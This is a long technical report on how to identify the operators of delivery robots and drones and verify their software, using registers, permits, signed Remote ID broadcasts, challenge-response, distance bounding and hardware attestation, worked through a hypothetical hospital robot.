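By mid-2026, GAO had closed two of its four recommendations. The FAA has built DiSCVR, an interface that lets authorised users retrieve a drone's registration, compliance and flight authorisation. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it under a formal agreement, but the Department of Justice opted out and has no direct access. GAO also accepted that the FAA now teaches local police about Remote ID, based on presentation materials from a March 2026 conference in Virginia where officials demonstrated a lookup application. Those materials indicate that the application exists, but they are rather weak evidence that a patrol officer in another state can use it.

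The other two recommendations remained open. For one, Homeland Security had promised its own police app for the end of August 2025, and GAO was still waiting for an answer to an enquiry it had sent in January 2026. The other, the fourth recommendation, concerned live data over a network, and the FAA pointed to a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight.

### The European approach to drones

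In the European Union, most drone operators register themselves once, in their own country, under Implementing Regulation 2019/947, and put the same number on every drone they fly. A companion regulation, 2019/945, requires a drone with direct remote identification to broadcast data including the operator's number, the drone's serial number and position, and the position of the pilot or, if that is unavailable, the take-off point.

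An American drone's broadcast identifies the aircraft, which a database then links to its owner, while a European drone's broadcast includes a number for the operator, which is more useful for finding out who is accountable. If a hospital leases a drone from a bank, the number should be the hospital's. But someone has to enter the new number when the lease begins and replace it when the lease ends, and until they do, the drone broadcasts the previous operator's number. Even when the number is current, a passer-by sees only the number, because national authorities hold the names.

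### Permits and plates for delivery robots

Pavement robots have no equivalent of Remote ID, and in the United States the nearest thing to a register is often a permit file at city hall. San Francisco's supervisors voted in December 2017 to require permits for delivery robots, with a limit of three per company and nine citywide. A permit file is good evidence of who the operator is, because the company had to identify itself to get the permit and the city holds the dated copy. A resident may be able to request the file under public-records law, but it may not show which of the company's robots was on which street.

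Some American states require a plate on the robot itself, but they differ on whose name it must show. Virginia requires a unique number and the owner's name and contact details. Florida requires the name and contact details of the operator, which its statute defines as the entity that controls or monitors the device's navigation. If a robot is leased, its owner and operator could be different companies. A verifier who reads a name off a plate in an unfamiliar state should first check whether the law there requires the owner's name or the operator's.

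In 2020 the trade association Silicon Valley Robotics proposed a broader scheme that would put licence plates on robots in public spaces. *Why we need a robot registry* (Robohub, 2020) describes a plate that would identify both the robot and the organisation responsible for it, linked to a database of owners and operators. The proposal draws on British principles from 2010, which include being able to find out who is responsible for any robot. It gives little detail and does not explain who would keep the database current. The plate would still have helped the cyclist more than China's code, because she needs the operator's name and the code would give her the maker's.

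### When the records name different parties

Even a good register usually has room for only one name, though several parties could be listed. Suppose the accident happened on 14 October. The papers on unit 17 show that a bank owns the robot and that the hospital leased it until 30 September. The city's permit is in the hospital's name until the end of December, and the login for the fleet software belongs to the contractor that supplies the remote staff. If the cyclist's lawyer wrote to any of these parties, it could truthfully reply that somebody else was responsible.

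The investigator has to ask who was accountable on a particular date and read each document with that date in mind. The permit shows who agreed to be answerable to the city. The lease or service contract shows who was entitled to use the robot and who had to supervise it. The insurance policy is often more revealing than either, because an insurer wants to know who will be operating which machines, and a company has little reason to pay premiums for someone else's robot. Transfer records, such as a sales invoice or a signed handover note, show when the robot changed hands, which may differ from the date in the contract.

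In this case, the handover note shows that the integrator collected the robot on 30 September, and the integrator's insurance lists unit 17 as a demonstration machine from 1 October. Two documents from different sources therefore point to the integrator. The permit still points to the hospital, probably because nobody cancelled it, and the city may object to that. The fleet login is the weakest evidence of the four because it shows only who opened the account, and the contractor's staff may have been working for the integrator that day.

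Contracts can also misstate who was in charge. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* (陈, 原 and 李, 2026), a guide by lawyers for companies that make or buy such machines, recommends finding out who chooses the AI model, who sets what the device may do, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the evidence needed to reconstruct an event. It suggests assigning responsibility according to who actually has these powers. The cyclist urgently needs to know who holds the evidence. If the hosting company has the logs and deletes them after 30 days, she needs to find that company before then, even if she hasn't yet worked out whom to sue.

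Better technical identification would not remove this work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. The paper counts robots and drones as agents, and proposes an independent registry that would tie each agent to an identified legal person and check its authority whenever it acts. The idea is attractive, but it is still only a design, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. The registry would have helped on 14 October only if the integrator had updated it when collecting the robot.

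### Where a lookup goes wrong

Most of the five steps fail to detect a copied label. If someone puts a genuine unit's number on another robot of the same product type, the register returns a valid entry that fits the machine, so a match is very weak evidence that the robot is the registered one. The open question to the operator is more likely to expose the copy, because the operator may know that the real unit is somewhere else. A second sighting can also expose it, since one robot cannot be in two districts at 14:05. Remote ID has the same weakness because its messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated. Only a signed broadcast or a similar proof would tie the number to the machine that sends it.

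Outdated entries are probably more common than copied labels, and they become more common as leasing spreads. Suppose a new operator takes three months on average to update the register. The entry is then wrong about 6% of the time if machines change hands every four years (3 months in every 48), and half the time if they change hands every six months. A verifier should ask when the entry last changed, and request both the current entry and the entry as it stood on the day of the incident.

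A missing entry is harder to interpret, because the verifier needs to know what the register is supposed to contain. Officials at the Department of Justice told GAO that Remote ID may help to separate registered drones from unregistered ones that might have a criminal purpose. But the American rules exempt recreational drones of 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) or less from registration, and drones without Remote ID may fly in designated areas such as certain club fields. A drone over a park that broadcasts no Remote ID could therefore be a toy that is exempt from registration.

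Where the register is closed to the public, a private person's practical option is to give the identifier and photographs to someone with access, usually the police or, for a collision, an insurer. They should do this quickly because footage from nearby cameras may be gone in a week, even though an identifier recorded with a time and place is still useful months later.

### Who should see the owner's name

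Privacy is a serious reason to close registers. Many drone owners are private individuals, and a public database would reveal their names to anyone, including people annoyed by the noise. The FAA withholds owners' details to protect their privacy and security, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts when federal agencies can disclose such records. In 2023, the FAA had to revise its official notice about the records before it could share them with police for investigations outside its own enforcement work.

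The American design keeps the pilot's name from the public, but anyone nearby with a suitable phone can read the position of the control station. An angry neighbour who can't look up the pilot can therefore walk over to them. A permanent serial number also lets the neighbour recognise the same drone week after week. Session IDs would prevent that, but they would not hide the pilot's position. The position is useful because it lets an officer find a pilot within minutes, and encrypting it for the police would require every patrol car to have the means to decrypt it.

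As Guangming Daily describes it, China's scan shows the maker and the product type, so it doesn't expose owners to passers-by. The objection is to the data the database collects, which includes a log of "work environments". That log is fairly harmless for a factory robot, but for a robot that helps an elderly man dress, it could amount to a record of his home, in a system built under a government ministry.

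A register could show different people different details. A passer-by might see the product type, whether the registration is current and, for a company's robot, the company's name. If the owner is a private individual, the passer-by could get a form that forwards a message without revealing the owner's address. Police would see the name after entering a case number, and the register would log who looked and why, so that the owner could check later. Companies have a weaker claim to secrecy than individuals, particularly when they send machines onto a public pavement to earn money. But an owner can ignore the cyclist's forwarded messages, and she will need a name and address to bring a claim, so there has to be a procedure, through a court or an insurer, for making the register disclose them.

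## Proving that an identifier belongs to the machine present

Looking up unit 17 helps the cyclist only if the robot that hit her was unit 17. Anyone who can read a number from a label, a barcode or a radio broadcast can repeat it. With ordinary Remote ID, an observer cannot tell whether a message came from the drone overhead or from a laptop within radio range, according to Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz (2024), in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification*. Encrypting the number would not help, because a copy of the encrypted number would work just as well. The real machine needs to prove that it holds a secret without revealing it.

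### Challenge and response

The standard method is for the verifier to set a small task that only the holder of the secret key can do. At the hospital's pharmacy door, it would go as follows:

1. The door sends the robot a challenge, which consists of a fresh random number, the door's name and the time.
2. A chip in the robot signs the challenge with unit 17's secret key, and the robot returns the signature and its certificate.
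3. The door checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
4. The door follows the chain of certificates up to the maker's root key, which the hospital installed beforehand.
5. The door checks that no certificate in the chain is on the current list of revocations.

A recording of yesterday's answer fails at step 3, because yesterday's signature covers a different number. The number has to be long, though. If the door chose among only 65,536 numbers (16 bits), someone with 1,000 recorded answers would have the right one about 1.5% of the time. With 128 bits, that chance is negligible. Including the door's name stops anyone from using an answer meant for the laundry to open the pharmacy.

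The method also depends on where the key is. Software can copy a key out of an ordinary file, whereas a protected chip signs on request and is built never to release the key. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots under the control of language models, has the same dependence in the other direction. Its operators sign orders that name a particular robot, and each robot rejects orders that name another. This works only if the robot has a trustworthy record of its own identity, which the paper suggests tying to a device certificate or a protected chip. (Such chips can often vouch for the robot's software too, but that is a separate check.)

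Revocation may be the weakest step in practice. If the door updates its list every midnight, a robot stolen at nine in the morning can open doors for another fifteen hours. The hospital could have the door refuse every robot when the door can't get a current list, but then a network fault would leave blood samples in the corridor.

### Signed broadcasts from drones

Remote ID is one-way, so nobody can send the drone a challenge. The drone has to sign something that changes constantly and that an observer can check, and the obvious choice is its position at a given second. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has built a design called DRIP around this idea. *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Architecture* (RFC 9434), by Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues (2023), describes the overall scheme, and RFC 9575, by Wiethuechter and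 colleagues, defines the messages.

A DRIP identifier is 16 bytes long. It contains the numbers of the registries responsible for the drone and a hash of those numbers together with the drone's public key. Unlike an ordinary serial number, it is therefore mathematically linked to a key. However, the hash has to be so short to fit into a radio message that someone with enough servers could find a second key that matches it. An observer therefore also needs an endorsement, which works like a certificate. The registry signs it, and a chain of endorsements links it to a root.

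The drone broadcasts the whole chain as it flies. It must send signed, changing data at least every five seconds, its own endorsement at least every minute and the higher endorsements at least every five minutes. A phone that already has the registries' keys can therefore check a drone offline within about a minute, if no messages are lost. But an offline phone can't tell whether a registry has since revoked the key. Card and colleagues planned to publish revocations through the internet's domain name system, but in 2023 the exact procedures were still undecided. Endorsements also expire, which limits how long a revoked one remains useful.

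Signatures take up scarce radio time, so the drone can send one signed list of hashes that covers about ten recent messages. In an example from RFC 9575, this raises one second's traffic from 16 radio frames to 25, compared with 36 if the drone repeated the messages in signed form.

If someone replays a recorded message, its signature is still valid but its position is old. Wiethuechter and colleagues therefore require the observer to compare the signed position with other evidence, such as seeing the drone there. If the two disagree, the observer must reject the message as if the signature were invalid. They suggest that apps colour-code the result: green if everything checks out, yellow if a key is missing, red if the check fails and orange if the same claimed sender has both passed and failed. Orange might appear when a real drone and an imitation use the same identifier.

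A DRIP identifier can also serve as a session ID, with the drone's serial number kept in a private registry. A neighbour could then confirm that the drone is registered without learning its serial number.

### Releasing the key a second later

*TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs less computation, for use on small transmitters. It uses a message authentication code, a short value that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver needs the same key to check the code, but anyone with that key could also forge one. To prevent this, the drone uses a technique called TESLA, in which it uses each key for one second and publishes it in the next, when it is too late to forge a message with it.

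Before the flight, the pilot's phone picks a random key Kₙ and hashes it repeatedly, so that Kᵢ₋₁ = hash(Kᵢ), until it reaches K₀. It sends K₀ to a trusted server and loads the other keys the flight needs into the drone, about 1,200 for 20 minutes. In second i, the drone broadcasts its message together with the previous key, Kᵢ₋₁, and a code made with Kᵢ. An observer waits a second for Kᵢ, uses it to check the code, then hashes it i times and compares the result with the server's K₀. Nobody can work out the next key from the published ones, because that would mean running the hash backwards.

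The researchers timed both methods on an ESP32-S3, a cheap circuit board of a kind already common in Remote ID transmitters. For a 100-byte message, a digital signature took 1.2 seconds, which is too slow for a drone that must broadcast every second. The code took 10 milliseconds and drew less power, so each message used roughly 1.3 millijoules instead of 260. With the code, the authentication data came to 68 bytes, compared with 139 for the signature alone.

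But the 1.2 seconds is for a signature with a 512-bit key, which Veara and colleagues chose to match the strength of their code. DRIP uses a lighter method, Ed25519, with 256-bit keys and 64-byte signatures. That should be considerably faster, though they did not test it. DRIP's smallest signed statement is 88 bytes, so the saving in size is also smaller.

They also simulated four drones crossing a 40-metre square and using each other's broadcasts to avoid collisions. Without authentication, five fake drones pushed all four off their paths. With TBRD, ten fake drones had no effect, because nobody had registered their keys with the server. The simulator could not model a radio channel, so the simulation tested the scheme's logic but not its performance in crowded airspace.

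The delay leaves every message unverified for a second, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres. The observer also has to contact the server eventually, while DRIP can work entirely offline. A saved TBRD message is also weaker evidence in a later dispute, because anyone can make a matching code once the key is public. The message therefore proves little without a reliable record of when it arrived. TBRD has an advantage if someone captures the drone, because the captor gets only the unused keys for that flight. A DRIP drone that uses a new key for every flight would limit the damage similarly.

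Most of this is not yet in use on drones. American rules require Remote ID but not authentication. Japan required authentication in 2024, under its own scheme. RFC 9575 has been a proposed standard since June 2024, but it specifies a design and reports no drones that use it. TBRD is a prototype, though Europe's Galileo navigation satellites have used TESLA itself operationally since July 2025.

### When the key is somewhere else

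A valid signature shows that someone or something used the key, but not that the key is inside the machine in front of the verifier. The signature is still valid if a workshop has moved the chip to another robot, or if an accomplice relays the challenge to the real robot somewhere else and sends back its answer. It is also valid if it was made with a copy of the key held outside the chip. Card and colleagues note that a drone's control station may generate the key, and they worry about keys leaking to component makers.

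The paper's most awkward example is a large, dangerous drone carrying a small, harmless one, or just its transmitter. The key is genuine, the registration is in order, and the aircraft is where the signed message places it. The paper leaves secure storage of the secret key outside the design's scope because even a perfectly protected key can travel on the wrong aircraft. A camera might help, because the visible drone would be larger than the registered one.

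### Signal strength and claimed position

A drone with a valid key can also sign a false position. In October, Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, proposed checking the claim against how strongly several receivers pick up the signal. In their model, measured in decibels:

received power = b − 10γ × log₁₀(distance) + noise

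Here b depends mainly on the transmitter's power, and γ on how quickly the signal fades. The verifier knows neither value but can plot the received power against the logarithm of the claimed distance to each receiver. The points lie close to a straight line if the claimed positions are true and tend to stray from it if they are false.

In the main simulation, six receivers were placed in a ring with a radius of 600 metres, and a moving drone reported a position 200 metres from its true one. After 20 messages, which took 20 seconds, the test detected the false position 67% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The highest detection rate possible for a test of this kind was 85%. An existing method, which estimates the drone's position and flags large differences from the reported one, detected only 1%, even with ten times as many false alarms.

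By the odds formula used earlier for self-reports, an alarm multiplies the odds of a false position by 670, while a pass divides them by only about 3. Alarms still need care because frequent testing produces false ones. At one false alarm per thousand tests, an honest drone tested every 20 seconds would trigger one about every five and a half hours, and a hundred such drones over a city would trigger one every three or four minutes.

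A larger false distance is not always easier to detect. If a drone broadcasts a position very far away, the distances from that position to all the receivers are nearly equal, and the unknown b and γ can explain almost any pattern of signal strength. In the least favourable direction, 20 messages would not be enough to detect an outward falsification with 90% reliability, however large it was. If the broadcast stated the transmitter's power, the worst-case evidence would be nine times as strong. A cruder check might already catch some of these cases. According to Card and colleagues, Remote ID carries only about a kilometre, so a phone should not be receiving messages from a drone whose broadcast position is 30 kilometres away.

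Hovering drones are harder to verify than moving ones, and the method can never verify a hovering drone with only three receivers. Dickerson and colleagues assume that the transmitter's power stays constant and that the noise at each receiver is independent. They have not yet tested the method outdoors.

### Visible motion and requested actions

Movement can also link a key to a body. *Real-Time Visual Tracking and Identification for a Team of Homogeneous Humanoid Robots* (2018) used it to tell identical robots apart. Each robot broadcast the direction it was facing, and a computer matched the broadcasts with camera footage over a short period. When several robots faced the same way, the method relied more on their positions. If unit 17 signs reports of its movements, a hospital could compare them with corridor footage in the same way. However, the robots in the study were cooperating, and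 nobody was trying to fool the camera.

*Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (2026) describes a method in which a robot encodes a message in slight variations of its ordinary motions, and only someone with the secret key can read the message from video. The paper suggests using this as a "physical handshake" that ties an identity to a particular body. On real hardware, the method recovered an 8-bit message split across four robots in ten seconds. A random guess at a message of that length would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing.

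A simpler option is to ask the machine to act on the spot, for example by turning left, reversing a metre or flashing a light. With eight possible actions, a sequence of three gives 512 combinations, so a recording is unlikely to match by luck. An impostor with a live accomplice could still pass, because the accomplice's robot could perform the actions while the real one signs the messages from another building. Wiethuechter and colleagues argue similarly that, for drones, a match makes it likely that the visible machine either holds the key or is cooperating with whoever does.

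### Measuring the delay

A relay takes time, and no accomplice can send a signal faster than light. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so one microsecond of unexplained round-trip delay allows for 150 metres of distance, there and back. Brands and Chaum introduced a check based on this in 1994, called distance bounding. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives the limit as:

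maximum time = 2 × maximum distance / speed of light + processing time

For a robot within 3 metres of a door, the signal's round trip takes at most 20 nanoseconds, but signing takes milliseconds. If the signing time varies by one millisecond, a relay 150 kilometres away could go undetected. *5G CATS* (2026), which applies timing to the smuggling of computer chips, does this calculation for optical fibre, where light is slower and each kilometre adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip. It sets the time limit so that 0.1% of honest replies fail. The gap between that limit and the fastest honest reply determines how far away an undetected relay can be.

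The robot and the door can do the slow calculations first, so that the door times only simple replies. In a protocol by Hancke and Kuhn, they share a key and exchange fresh random numbers, then use the key and the numbers to compute two lists of bits. In each round, the door picks a list at random and the robot immediately replies with the next bit from it. A distant accomplice who has to answer in time without knowing the lists has at most a 3/4 chance of passing each round, and at most about a 0.01% chance of passing 32 rounds in a row.

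This needs special hardware, since timing in ordinary Wi-Fi software can easily vary by many microseconds. Ultra-wideband radios are much better suited. The common chips in *Beyond Feasibility* (2026) record arrival times in steps of 15.65 picoseconds, in which a radio signal travels 4.69 millimetres. Reflections from walls and metal beds would make the real accuracy worse, but the check at the door only has to distinguish between a key 3 metres away and one in the next building. Even then, the timing shows only that the key is nearby, and it could be in the bag of someone walking beside the robot.

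### Unit 17 at the ward door

Suppose a robot, unit 17, arrives at a ward with a drawer of medicines. The door sends a challenge, checks the signature and certificates, and finds no revocation. It then runs 32 timed rounds with a distance limit of 3 metres. Finally, it picks a random movement, a quarter turn to the left, and a camera above the door confirms that the robot makes it. A nurse can see that only one robot is in the corridor and nobody is standing next to it.

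| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Something used unit 17's key just now, and the maker certified that key | The key may be elsewhere, or someone may have copied it |
| Revocation list | Nobody had reported the key by the last update | The theft may be more recent |
| Timed rounds | The key is within about 3 metres | It may be in a bag or another casing |
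| Requested turn | The visible robot responds to the door's request | An accomplice may be steering it |
| Nurse's look | No second robot or person is nearby | Someone may have put the chip inside a different robot |

Together, these checks make it very likely that unit 17's chip is inside the robot at the door. They would also reveal that the workshop had mixed up the outer panels, because the door's screen would show unit 23 while the robot's label would read 17. If the workshop had swapped the circuit boards instead, the keys would have moved with them, and the hospital would have to decide whether "unit 17" means the frame or the board. A technician would have to open the casing to find out what had happened.

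A pass does not show which software or AI model is running, whether a contractor's employee made the turn with a joystick, or whether the hospital's lease is still valid.

The door will sometimes reject the real robot too. If 0.5% of genuine visits fail a check and the hospital's robots make 400 visits a day, staff will have to admit a robot by hand about twice a day. They may soon do this without looking closely, so the hospital should require a second check for those visits, such as a call to the pharmacy to ask where unit 17 is supposed to be.

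## Checking the software through hardware attestation

The checks at the ward door could not show what software unit 17 was running, because the chip and its key stay the same when somebody replaces the software. Asking the software for its own hash would only produce another self-report, since an altered program could return the hash of the original. Hardware attestation avoids this problem by measuring each program before it starts, when it cannot yet interfere with the result.

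### Measured boot

When a robot's computer boots, a small program in read-only memory loads a bootloader. The bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the programs that drive the robot. In a measured boot, each stage also sends a hash of the next one to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM holds a secret key and a set of registers, each with room for one hash.

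No program can write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only hand the chip a measurement, and the chip then calculates:

new value = H(old value joined to measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and "joined" means the chip puts the two values end to end before hashing them. A program cannot remove an earlier measurement because nobody can reverse the hash, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of their guide to the TPM. The registers return to their starting values only when the machine restarts, which also restarts the measuring.

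For unit 17, the whole process would go as follows:

1. The program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, sends the hash to the chip and runs the bootloader.
2. The bootloader does the same with the kernel and its settings.
3. The kernel does the same with the driving program.
4. A verifier sends the robot a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs that number together with the register values. Engineers call the result a quote.
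6. The verifier checks the signature and the number, and compares the register values with reference values.

Nothing measures the program in step 1, so the verifier has to trust it. The chip cannot make up for a bad program in that step, because it only records the measurements that other components send it.

A real boot has many more measurements. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces the log of an ordinary Linux computer, in which 136 measurements went into the registers. Measurements can cover settings as well as programs. On Linux machines that use the systemd bootloader, systemd measures the bootloader's configuration file and, in many cases, the options passed to the kernel.

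### One changed file

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, but a toy version with three-digit numbers works the same way. The register starts at 0, and each new value is the remainder when 31 × old value + measurement is divided by 997. Suppose somebody edits the settings file to raise the robot's top speed, which changes the file's hash from 655 to 118.

| Item | Measurement | Register with the original files | Register with the edited settings |
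|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 87 | 895 | 895 |
| Settings file | 655, or 118 after the edit | 484 | 944 |
| Driving program | 230 | 279 | 581 |

The verifier expects 279 but receives 581. The driving program is unchanged, but the register already held an unexpected value when the program's measurement went into it, so the final value differs too.

Under the toy rule, a dishonest program could calculate that one more measurement, of 214, would bring the register from 581 back to 279. The real rule needs a proper hash to prevent this. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement.

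The verifier cannot tell from the number 581 which file changed. The robot therefore also sends a log of the individual measurements, and the verifier repeats the calculation from the log. If the result matches the signed register, the log is complete and unaltered, and the verifier can compare it with the reference values line by line. Here, the verifier would find that the settings file on the third line had changed and could ask who had edited it. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) describes how the log and registers are compared with a manifest of expected values.

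### Who produces the report and who relies on it

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for attestation. It is an informational document of the IETF, the internet standards body, and it separates three roles. The attester, here the robot, produces the evidence. The verifier examines the evidence. The relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion, as the pharmacy door does when it opens or stays shut.

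If the doors examined the evidence themselves, every door in the hospital would need an up-to-date list of acceptable software. A separate verifier avoids this, and its result can reach the door in two ways. With a "passport", unit 17 sends its evidence to the verifier each morning, receives a signed result and presents it at every door. With a "background check", the robot gives its evidence to the door, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. The passport still works if the network fails at noon, but it describes the robot as it was that morning.

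A separate verifier also limits who sees the details, because it can check the evidence and send the door just a yes or a no. The evidence lists exact software versions, and anyone who learns that a robot runs an old version with a known weakness knows how to attack it.

If the maker runs the verifier, the door receives a signed approval from the company whose product it is checking, and the hospital is back to relying on the maker's word. The hospital could instead run the verifier itself or hire someone with no stake in the result. It would not have to invent the procedure, because *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes a workflow for network equipment that a robot maker could probably adapt.

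### Which of the robot's computers the report covers

A robot contains several computers. The main board may pass every check while a motor controller, a small computer with its own software, ignores the speed limit that the main board sends it. The graphics processor that runs the AI model usually has its own built-in software too. The hospital's robots also get their routes from a server in another city, and a report from the robot does not cover that server.

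Birkholz and colleagues describe such machines as composite devices. Their example is a large internet router with many slots, each of which produces its own evidence. One main slot collects all the evidence and sends it to the verifier. In a robot, the main board would collect evidence from the parts that can produce it. Many small controllers have no protected key, so the main board can only pass on the version numbers they report.

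Even when every part supplies valid evidence, a verifier still needs to know which chip belongs to which component. IETF's *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022), a draft about requesting such evidence, does not specify how the verifier learns this. With twenty robots and three chips in each, the hospital would need a reliable list of sixty keys and where each one is. The maker's assembly records are the obvious source, but a workshop that swaps a board has to update them.

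The AI model's weights may not be in the report either. They are a data file that a program opens after the boot has finished, and an ordinary measured boot stops before that point. Somebody has to write the driving program so that it hashes the weights and sends the result to the chip before using them. The program has to do the same for the instructions that give a language model its name, the distance at which the robot stops for a person, and the address of the remote server. Hashing a 14-gigabyte file at one gigabyte per second takes only 14 seconds. A verifier should ask for a list of what the robot measures before relying on a match, because a match is no evidence about the AI model if the weights aren't on the list.

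Makers have their own reason to attest AI models. Birkholz and colleagues describe a maker that delivers its model encrypted and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation, so that customers cannot copy the model. This would help the hospital a little, because it would know that the declared model had reached a genuine device, but it still would not know whether the device was using that model.

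The company hosting the remote server would have to provide a separate report that includes the hash of the weights. The report should also include the public key the server uses to connect to the robots, because otherwise the company could attest one server and plan the routes on another.

### A security chip on a small robot

*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment with a TPM on a real robot. The robot was a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled machine with a cheap Raspberry Pi computer on board. It ran ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which many robot makers build their software on, and received commands over Wi-Fi. Before joining the network, the robot had to answer a challenge with the TPM's key and pass a check of the TPM's register values. This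 added 314 milliseconds to the start-up time.

That figure suggests that the delay is small enough to include attestation even in a cheap robot. But the researchers describe only one robot, although they write of a fleet. They also report no trial in which they altered the robot's software or presented an unregistered chip, so it is unknown how often the check would catch either.

The high success rates in the paper, 20 out of 20 and 19 out of 20, are for a different defence. The team placed a computer between the command station and the robot to replace genuine speed commands with false ones. This was possible because the researchers left the robot's ROS 2 messages unencrypted, as they consider encryption too slow for control loops on small computers. Attestation at start-up cannot detect such an attack because the attack does not change the robot's own software.

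To detect the intruding computer, the command station sent 50 messages a second and added small random variations to the gaps between them. The robot checked over five seconds whether the gaps still had the expected statistical pattern, which the intruding computer's delays distorted. The check caught all 20 attacks and gave one false alarm in 20 runs without an attack. At that rate, a robot that checked every five seconds would raise 36 false alarms an hour, but one false alarm in 20 runs is too little data to estimate the rate with confidence.

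### A drone that records its own software

*Privadome* (Pillai, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier prototype that measures the software more than once. It is meant to let people on the ground check that a delivery drone blurs its camera footage before other programs on board use it. The processor has an ordinary area for the drone's programs and a protected area that those programs cannot read or alter. Each time a program starts, software in the protected area measures the kernel, ROS 2 and its security extension. It stores the result with the time and a list of the data that the new program may send and receive. Anyone who asks gets this record, signed by the protected hardware.

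The team tested the design on a development board similar to the computers in many commercial drones. With the design, a camera program took 10.66 seconds to start instead of 4.78. That delay is tolerable before take-off but could be a problem if a program crashed and had to restart in flight.

The design assumes that a large retailer will equip its drones honestly, but not that the contractors who fly them can be trusted. Attestation suits that relationship because the retailer knows what software should be on the drone and wants to know whether somebody else has changed it. The hospital could likewise use attestation to check on the integrator that installs its updates.

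Pillai and colleagues acknowledge a gap between when software is checked and when it is used. Their record shows that the software was unaltered when a program started. Someone who later exploits an unknown flaw in the running software can change its behaviour without changing the record. They point to methods that could expose such a change by recording the path a program takes through its code, but their prototype doesn't include them.

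Asking for reports more often does not necessarily narrow this gap. The verifier's random number proves that the chip signed the report recently, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the measurements in it can be much older. If unit 17 last restarted three weeks ago, a report signed a second ago still describes the files it loaded then. The hospital could restart its robots every night, so that no measurement was more than a day old, or have protected software measure the running programs again at intervals. Either would shorten the gap but not remove it, because the software can change the moment after a measurement.

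### Where the reference values come from

Birkholz and colleagues expect reference values to typically come from the manufacturer, which is practical because the manufacturer knows what it released. The IETF is working on a common format for delivering these values, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a 2026 draft of it.

With the maker's list, a verifier can detect changes made by anyone else, but not anything wrong with the release itself. If Volkswagen's diesel cars had used attestation, they would all have passed, because the software that cheated in the emissions tests was the official version. Attestation could still have helped the investigators, who would have known that whatever they found in one car's software was also in every other car with the same hash.

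An outsider can do better by starting from the source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler turns this text into the file that the robot runs. Compiling the same text twice often produces slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. A reviewer can then read the source code, compile it and check whether its hash matches the maker's reference value. If a second organisation gets the same hash on its own computers, the hospital does not have to trust either one alone.

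Repeating the training is a poor way to check an AI model's weights. Training a large network takes enormous computing power, and a second run rarely gives exactly the same weights, partly because the processors add up numbers in a slightly different order each time. A reviewer can still test one particular file of weights and publish its hash. A matching hash in the robot's hardware attestation then shows that the robot has the file the reviewer tested.

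The maker might also send a special release to one customer or one regulator. A public log that allows additions but no deletions makes this harder to hide. The maker enters the hash of every release in the log, and verifiers reject any hash that is not there. The maker could still prepare a special release for unit 17, but other customers would see an entry that matched none of their robots and could ask about it. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one. However, someone independent has to watch the log and compare copies of it, in case its operator shows different versions to different people.

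If the maker refuses to release its source code, a reviewer can work with the compiled programs. Pillai and colleagues suggest that a drone operator give these to an auditor, who uses the attestation reports to check that they are the programs the drone launched. The auditor then searches them for instructions that would let a program communicate outside its declared channels. This search finds only the kind of fault the auditor looks for, but a maker may agree to it more readily than to releasing its source code.

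Reviews also take time. If the maker releases an update every two weeks and a review takes six, the newest reviewed release is about three updates old. The hospital then has to choose between running unreviewed software and waiting for security fixes. It will probably have to accept several releases at once, which makes the line-by-line comparison more important. With five components and four accepted releases of each, a list of legitimate final values would need 1,024 entries, one for each combination, while a list of individual hashes would need only 20.

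### Robots that keep learning

A fixed list works only if the weights stay the same between releases. Some robots adjust their own weights, store memories and add new skills as they work. If unit 17 learned from the day's trips every night, its weights would fail the comparison every morning, and the verifier could not tell the learning from tampering.

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes identifying such a robot by the hash of a machine-readable contract that its operator writes. The contract lists what the robot is for, what it may not do, which skills and kinds of memory it has, which bodies it may use, who may update it and how auditors can check it. The hash stays the same however much the robot's weights change.

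A fixed program outside the AI model enforces the contract. It intercepts each action the model proposes, works out what the action would read, write, change or spend, and blocks anything the contract does not allow. The robot can learn freely within these limits, and a signed log records the changes. Widening the limits requires the operator's digital signature and produces a new hash. For example, Unit 17 could learn by itself to slow down near the children's ward, but the hospital would have to sign a new contract before the robot could unlock a drug cabinet, and anyone could see that the identity had changed.

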